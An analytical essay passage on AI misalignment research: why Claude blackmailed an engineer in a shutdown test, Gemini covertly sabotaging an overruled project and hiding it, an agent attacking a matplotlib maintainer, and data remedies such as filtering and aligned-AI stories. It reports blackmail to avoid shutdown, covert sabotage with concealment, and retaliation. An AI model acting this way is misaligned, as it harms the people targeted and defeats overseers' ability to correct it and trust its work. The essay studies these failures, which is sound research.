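Omohundro argued long before these models existed that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. If that is why Claude blackmailed Kyle, it would have done so even if it had never been trained on science fiction.

The model's written reasoning supports this view. In some runs its goal was to serve American interests. It wrote that a shutdown would prevent it from doing so, that the affair gave it leverage, and that using that leverage might count as blackmail. It also wrote, "The stakes are high," and went ahead. The reasoning expresses no anger at Kyle or wish for revenge.

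But the goal can't be the whole explanation. According to Hryszko, models in the original study blackmailed people even when the replacement had the same goals. An AI acting only to advance American interests should have had no reason to resist that replacement. Gomez also found two models that used sensitive information to pressure people when nothing threatened the models or their goals.

Chen and colleagues add a reason to doubt that self-preservation is special. Agents took risky actions in 15.8 per cent of the scenarios about resisting shutdown and in 26 per cent of those where the temptation was a shortcut. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models harder against resisting shutdown. If so, the low figure is a result of that training and doesn't show how the models would have behaved without it.

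The two explanations can both be true. A model may first have to learn from text that AIs pursue their goals to the end, and then work out for itself that blackmail would help. Its logical-sounding reasoning could also be imitation, since the calculating computer is one of the oldest characters in science fiction. Nobody has separated the two explanations for current models. For much more capable models, the explanation based on goals is more worrying, because cleaning up the training data wouldn't fix the problem.

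### A remedy and a cause

Anthropic argues that old stories about AI led Claude to blackmail, partly because new stories about well-behaved AIs made it blackmail less. That doesn't establish that the old stories caused the problem, just as the fact that aspirin cures headaches doesn't show that a lack of aspirin causes them.

Other remedies also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations contain no villain and no threats to the AI. Their success doesn't show that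 Claude blackmailed Kyle because it had given too little advice, so a remedy can work without showing what caused the misbehaviour.

Defenders of Anthropic's explanation can reasonably point out that the stories worked although they weren't about blackmail, and that the improvement from such documents lasted through later training. Both results make it more plausible that documents from pretraining shaped the behaviour in the first place. Claude could have learned to blackmail from villains in its training data even if lessons in ethics are the quickest way to stop it.

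This argument gives some reason to think that pretraining text affects how an AI behaves under pressure. It gives much less reason to think that science fiction has a particular effect, and no reason to think that stories revised in a workshop do.

### After Kyle became famous

The original test has nearly stopped being useful. Every new Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on it, according to The Next Web. One of them, Haiku 4.5, had trained on scenarios built like the test, so its score is unsurprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved more than later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

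*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rerunning the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on models from several companies. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action. The paper suggests that developers now have defences against these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and it calls for harder, less familiar ones. With so few runs, the tests could also have missed harmful actions that occur a few per cent of the time.

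Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new situations in which models act in misaligned ways, and they describe some in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project to remove a model's ability to report on itself. After Gemini objected twice, the project leader told it that the decision was final, restricted its right to post, and scheduled the run for ten at night. Gemini secretly replaced a file with one full of zeros so that the run would appear to succeed but change nothing.

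Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Only one of the other eleven models hid anything, and it did so once. The same doubts apply as at Summit Bridge, because an overruled objection and a ten o'clock deadline make a good plot, and the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures. In 12 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

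Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that no researcher set up. An AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs, and the volunteer in charge rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision. This resembles the revenge that computers take in fiction, but some people also react this way when a stranger on the internet rejects their work, and a model's training data contains many examples of that.

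## Filtering, labelling and adding stories in training data

A developer worried about treacherous computers in fiction can remove those stories from the training data, keep them with a label attached, or add stories in which the AI behaves well. Researchers have trained models to test removal and addition, but the case for labels relies more on experiments with other kinds of text.

### What a keyword list catches

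Tice and colleagues filtered AI out of their training data with a blocklist of nearly 700 terms. Some terms are enough on their own to remove a document, including the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies, and technical terms such as "transformer", a common design for language models. Other terms count only in pairs, so a document is removed if it contains both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills", "dangerous" or "goals".

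The program doesn't check whether the two words have anything to do with each other. It would remove a story in which a robot vacuum cleaner stops at the top of dangerous stairs, and probably one about an electrician mending a transformer. It flagged a podcast transcript that consists mostly of an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a guest's remark about genocide between rival species.

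The list can also miss stories it is meant to catch. In one version of the ward story, the rota AI empties a night shift and holds the hospital to ransom. In another, it forges a letter from its manager. Neither version contains any of the negative words that Tice and colleagues give as examples, so the list would catch them only if they contained one of its other terms. A lot of competent fiction avoids such words. Stating that the computer "deceives" people spoils the twist, and a writing workshop would probably advise against it, so a keyword list is likely to catch clumsily written villains more reliably than well-written ones.

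Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which showed misaligned AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people. Their list caught all 230, but this is expected because they designed it to do so while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. Most of the labelled documents also came from web pages with science fiction terms and from writing on AI safety, so they may not have included a story about a polite rota program with a secret.

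A language model that read each document would probably make fewer such mistakes. Anthropic has tried something similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining set, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Fiction is harder to judge, because a story in which a computer lies may condemn lying, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any document. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model, mostly when the data take the form of fiction and role-play.

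### What goes out with the villains

The blocklist removed 46.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the pretraining data, or 9.3 per cent. In a funding proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guesses that a training set of a trillion words has about a billion words of fiction about AI, or 0.1 per cent, and that the AI misbehaves in 70 per cent of it. If the 0.1 per cent figure is roughly right, such fiction made up at most about 1 per cent of the removed text. Tice and colleagues found that the blocklist mainly caught technical documents, articles and essays, on subjects from software to ecology.

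After post-training, the model trained without this text did almost as well on general tests as the unfiltered one, averaging 48 per cent against 49. But in the personality test before post-training, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on the nasty traits and closer to what random answers would give. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of how an AI should behave.

Some researchers fear that filtering could have a worse effect later in training. Developers' rewards are imperfect, so a model will sometimes come across a way to cheat. A model trained on no text about such cheating has less evidence that its developers would object. It would also give poor advice about the risks of AI. Tice and colleagues' experiment tested neither concern.

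The researchers treat filtering as secondary mainly because adding good examples worked much better, even on unfiltered data. Doing both helped a little more. Before post-training, a model trained with good examples made misaligned choices on 9 per cent of the article questions, which fell to 4 per cent when its data was also filtered. They also think it matters that the good examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which the filtered model had hardly ever seen. They would keep filters for special cases, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being watched. They call their own keyword method "likely unsuitable for production training runs".

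### Marking a story as a story

Labelling keeps the text in the training data but is meant to change what the model learns from it. Models learn to predict text from what comes before it, so they can learn to use the word "fiction" at the top of a document to predict the rest.

Suppose a training set has 100 documents in which an AI makes a decision. Sixty are stories, and the AI is hostile in 45 of them. The other 40 are factual, and the AI is hostile in 4. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should predict hostility 49 per cent of the time. If the documents are reliably labelled, the model can learn to predict it 75 per cent of the time in stories and 10 per cent of the time in factual documents.

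Labels help only if the model believes its situation is real. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude read the emails at Summit Bridge as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, labels would have raised Claude's expectation from 49 to 75 per cent in the very case that worried its developers.

A label could instead mark the behaviour as unwanted, for example with a preface saying that no developer would want an AI to behave like the one in the story. Tice and colleagues suggest adding new context to existing text about misaligned AI, but didn't try it. They point to research on inoculation prompting, in which researchers train a model on bad behaviour together with an instruction to behave that way. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to repeat it without the instruction. Kutasov and colleagues did the reverse, putting an instruction to stop at nothing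 in front of well-behaved replies. They report that this reduced misbehaviour by more, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well in spite of the instruction.

It is less clear whether labelling a story would change its effect on a model. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* suggests that a label can matter, since models copied harmful answers much less when the prompt presented them as somebody else's documents. Anthropic's own stories about well-behaved AIs suggest the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues made the stories clearly fictional, but training on them still changed what the model did with an email account in a test. If the model kept fiction separate from its expectations of real AIs, it should have learned little from the stories, unless it treated the test as fiction too.

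Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by training three copies of a small model on the same hostile stories. One copy would get accurate labels, one no labels, and one labels on documents picked at random, to show whether the meaning of the label made any difference. The researchers would then need to test each copy on plain factual questions and on scenes with a plot.

Amateur fiction would be easy to label on AO3, where writers tag their own work, and nyuuzyou's copy of the archive kept those tags. Labelling would be hard on r/nosleep, where nobody may admit that a story is invented. A crawler that copies a story there about a haunted rota computer will also copy comments from twenty people who treat it as true and advise the nurse to get out.

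### Stories for Claude

An aligned-AI story shows an AI character behaving well, usually so that a model can train on it. Kutasov and colleagues began with 14 million tokens of these stories. To generate them, they gave a pretrained model the text of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. They then added a note saying that Claude had studied the constitution and written stories about superintelligent AI, followed by a title. Pretrained models continue the text they are given, so the model wrote a story to go with the title.

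The next step was synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. One base model trained on the stories and then on ordinary conversations, while another trained only on the conversations. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less on tests that tempt an AI to do harm.

A second set of about 12,000 stories, totalling 30 million tokens, has a narrator who describes the AI's thoughts and the reasons for its decisions. The AI also shows what the researchers call good "mental health" by setting boundaries, coping with its own self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many of the stories are only about an awkward exchange with a user. Adding this set to other training documents divided the rate of misbehaviour by a further 1.3 to 3, so a rate of 30 per cent would fall to between 23 and 10 per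 cent. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the emotional balance matters, but say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

The largest fall they reported in the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent, came from combining stories with documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. Because the stories and documents were used together, the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed. The researchers had also tried putting the same facts into conversations, but the model learned them less well. They suspect that a model that sees an assistant state unfamiliar facts may learn that the assistant makes things up.

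Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma lowered the average rate on three tests to about 1 per cent, the same as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each of its draft replies with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

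These results don't show that advice works better than fiction, because the experiments began with different models and the figures measure different things. The advice experiment started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average. The story experiments started from a base model, and the fall to 19 per cent is for blackmail alone. Kutasov and colleagues found that the methods' effects add up, and they use several at once.

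Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues present good examples as a complete remedy. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Tice and colleagues gave their four finished models further training on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on millions of documents about good AIs. Training on those documents also lowered that model's scores on tests of general ability by about 4 points, compared with about 2 points for models that got them only late in training.

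### Five thousand novels

Outside the AI companies, the best-known attempt to add stories is Hyperstition, a project run by Aaron Silverbook. In his proposal, he estimated that existing fiction included 700 million words with a misbehaving AI and 300 million with a good one. A model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he thought about $7,000 would double the good share. A grant programme gave him $5,000.

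The project produced 5,000 novels, each with a helpful AI companion who, as Silverbook puts it, "doesn't turn evil in the third act". *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook's first progress report, explains why nearly all the novels have borrowed plots. Models were bad at keeping track of the questions a story had raised and at ending it at the right point. Blog readers sent in about 200 plots, but most were too sketchy for a model to follow. Silverbook therefore had models summarise popular fiction that was out of copyright, which gave about 2,000 outlines, and took another 3,000 from the WikiPlots collection. Each novel also got three random storytelling devices from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues them.

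Borrowed plots also supply their own conflict, an advantage he doesn't mention. *Huckleberry Finn* already has a violent father and a dangerous river, so a writer who borrows its plot doesn't need the AI to cause trouble.

The next set was 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Their heroes are angelic beings called by a placeholder name, "XXF", and each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The stories were meant to avoid competing with existing fiction about AI. A model would learn about a kind of being with no bad history, and developers would then tell the model that it was one of these beings.

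Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice and colleagues' study, ran the experiment. Silverbook's second report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the results mildly positive, while the study lists them under negative results. The data give some support to both descriptions. A model that trained on the stories and was then told it was one of the beings in them made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, but it did far worse than models trained on the targeted documents about AI. It had also trained on filtered data, which lowers the rate of misaligned choices by itself, so the stories may account for little of the improvement.

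Silverbook concluded that fiction seems to work less well than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He thinks his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough for training, and he proposes a version of the toddler cartoon CocoMelon for models. The comparison behind his conclusion was uneven because the dense documents were about AI. Tice and colleagues say that a fair test would need equally dense documents about the made-up being. Silverbook also doubts that developers should tell a working model that it is an angel, since it isn't one.

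### Doctor Apocalypse

Hyperstition's writers had trouble with some of the principles, such as that the AI should minimise existential risk (dangers that could end humanity) and that it must not be racist. The obvious antagonist for the first is somebody Silverbook calls Doctor Apocalypse, and for the second, a very racist man. Silverbook reports that the project got round this problem "sometimes".

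A story needs opposition, and the quickest source is a character who wants the opposite of what the hero wants. That need turned the rota AI into a blackmailer, and here it produces Doctor Apocalypse as a villain for the AI to oppose. GPT-4 similarly wrote Beguš a story with a human blackmailer and a loyal android. Such a story portrays the AI favourably, but a model trained on it learns very little about judgement, because anybody can see that Doctor Apocalypse is wrong.

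A story can have a good deal of conflict over a principle without any character opposing that principle. The rota AI might notice that the nurses who trained abroad work nearly every Christmas. No one is racist, and nobody planned this. It happens because leave requests open in June and are announced only on a noticeboard in a building those nurses never visit. The AI has to decide whether to tell the nurses who trained abroad, and what to say to the nurses who have already booked flights.

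### The ward with a better AI

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, has a page for collecting stories about aligned AI. The page calls for characters far more selfless than real people, in the hope that a short prompt could later call up the whole character in a model trained on the stories. Contributors can also submit existing fiction if they note where it falls short and suggest edits. Kutasov and colleagues also require their stories to show readers the AI's reasons. Tice and colleagues' documents show the AI considering the wrong choice.

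None of this rules out the three conventions that have got the rota AI into so much trouble:

> Every March the rota AI sent Bridget two birthday messages, and she thought it must like her. On Wednesday it read the new system's first rota. Friday night depended on a nurse called Kane, who hadn't answered a call in nine years. If the rota AI kept quiet, the ward would be a nurse short and Mr Osei would want the rota AI back. It would have liked to stay, but it told him about Kane. "You would say that," he said. "You're the one we're getting rid of." "Yes," the rota AI wrote. "So ask somebody who isn't." He asked Bridget. "Kane?" she said. "That's me. I got married." "Then it's my mistake," the rota AI wrote, "and the new system copied it from me. I should have wondered why she never rang back. Could I have Thursday to look for other mistakes?"

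The conflict comes from Mr Osei's reasonable suspicion, since an AI that didn't want to go would have good reason to find fault with its replacement. The AI wants something for itself but gives it up for something it cares about more. When Mr Osei doesn't accept its word, it finds another way and leaves the decision to him. The birthday messages prepare the surprise, and nobody has hidden anything, since the AI didn't know that Kane and Bridget were the same person.

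The twist also makes the AI look worse, which is useful in a training story. A character who is always right can't show a model how to admit an error without grovelling or making excuses.

A critic could still object to the sentence about wanting to stay, because it repeats the idea that an AI will mind being replaced. A developer who thought that expectation did harm could cut the sentence, but without the temptation the choice would mean little. By Silverbook's standard, the scene also has too little useful content for training data, since it includes details such as birthday messages and a marriage. He might prefer a page of statements that rota AIs always report mistakes.

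### Who reads them

In the essay *Machining Friction*, an educator who entered Hyperstition's contest for better machine-written fiction accepts that kind stories may improve models but doesn't find the novels gripping. The educator mainly objects that any part of a model's story could be swapped for another. People had admired a line in a ChatGPT story where the narrator calls itself "a democracy of ghosts". The educator asked for alternatives, got eleven, and thought any of them would have worked. The educator also points out that nobody would describe Jorge Luis Borges as "helpful, harmless, and honest", the qualities developers want in an assistant.

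Dullness matters less in training data than in a bookshop because a model can't get bored, and if Silverbook is right about repetition, dullness may even help. The charge of propaganda is harder to dismiss. If a company ordered thousands of stories in which AI is wise and kind for people to read, they would look like propaganda, and anyone can read Hyperstition's novels online.

Kind machines in fiction can mislead people in ways that hostile ones don't. In *Justice for Dr. Pulaski* (2026), ADH, a self-described critical futurist, remembers being indignant at Dr. Pulaski in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* for mispronouncing the android Data's name and disputing that he is a person. After rewatching those scenes, ADH thinks that "Pulaski has a point". A developer might want a character like Data in a training set, but a viewer who grew up loving him might also give a chatbot more credit than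 it deserves.

Stories about hostile machines, however, can be useful warnings. Filtering a training set leaves the books available, so people lose those warnings only if writers stop producing them or if people rely on a model that was never trained on any. Models may need the warnings too. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' study describe the harmful choice in order to reject it, and in the last ward story the reader learns exactly what the AI would gain by keeping quiet.

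### Should writers hold back?

*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history and hardly any good ones. Finn, who heads a university centre for science and the imagination, broadly welcomes Anthropic's stories and thinks that removing bad text isn't enough without them. His argument is about training data, but an amateur who has drafted a story about a murderous computer might wonder whether she ought to publish it.

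She probably doesn't need to hold back her story. At 1,000 words, it would be one ten-billionth of a training set of ten trillion words. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens of synthetic documents, so a developer could add a document as long as hers for less than a tenth of a cent, though nobody has shown that one good story cancels one bad one. She would be giving up something she wanted to write to save a company almost nothing. If thousands of writers held back, the effect might be larger, but readers would also lose more. Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from adding good examples, without removing any hostile stories.

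Science fiction authors have a related worry about human readers. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, Anders (2026) describes struggling with the ethics of writing about self-aware computers, because technology companies turn such stories into publicity and people assume that any AI she invents is a comment on ChatGPT. She asked Ted Chiang, who wrote *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, about this. He told her that no writer can guarantee that readers will understand, and that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading".

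Chiang does suggest ways to make a misreading less likely. A writer can set the story in the distant future or an invented world, explain the machine's workings so carefully that nobody takes it for a language model, or write about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible. These methods might work on people, but a model in training could still learn how fictional machines behave from a story set ten thousand years from now. Chiang's remark applies to models at least as well as to the people he had in mind.

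### Whose job it is

Developers choose the training data, can measure its effects, and make money from the resulting models. Most of the writers never agreed to have their work used. IFLScience notes, in an article on the blackmail research, that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who allege that it trained on their work without permission or payment. It would be odd to also ask these writers to portray AI more kindly. Finn's comparison supports this, since parents, not horror novelists, are responsible for choosing a child's bedtime story. Even Silverbook, who wanted to flood the internet with portrayals of kind AIs, writes that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed".

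Writers can choose to offer their stories as training data through the Alignment Forum, which asks contributors to waive copyright or give everyone explicit permission to train on their work. Others opt out, as Anders does by using tags to ask more than thirty crawlers and AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl, not to index his newsletter. If developers respect such requests, and the writers who make them are the ones who think hardest about machines, more of the AI characters in future training data will come from people who didn't object or from other models.
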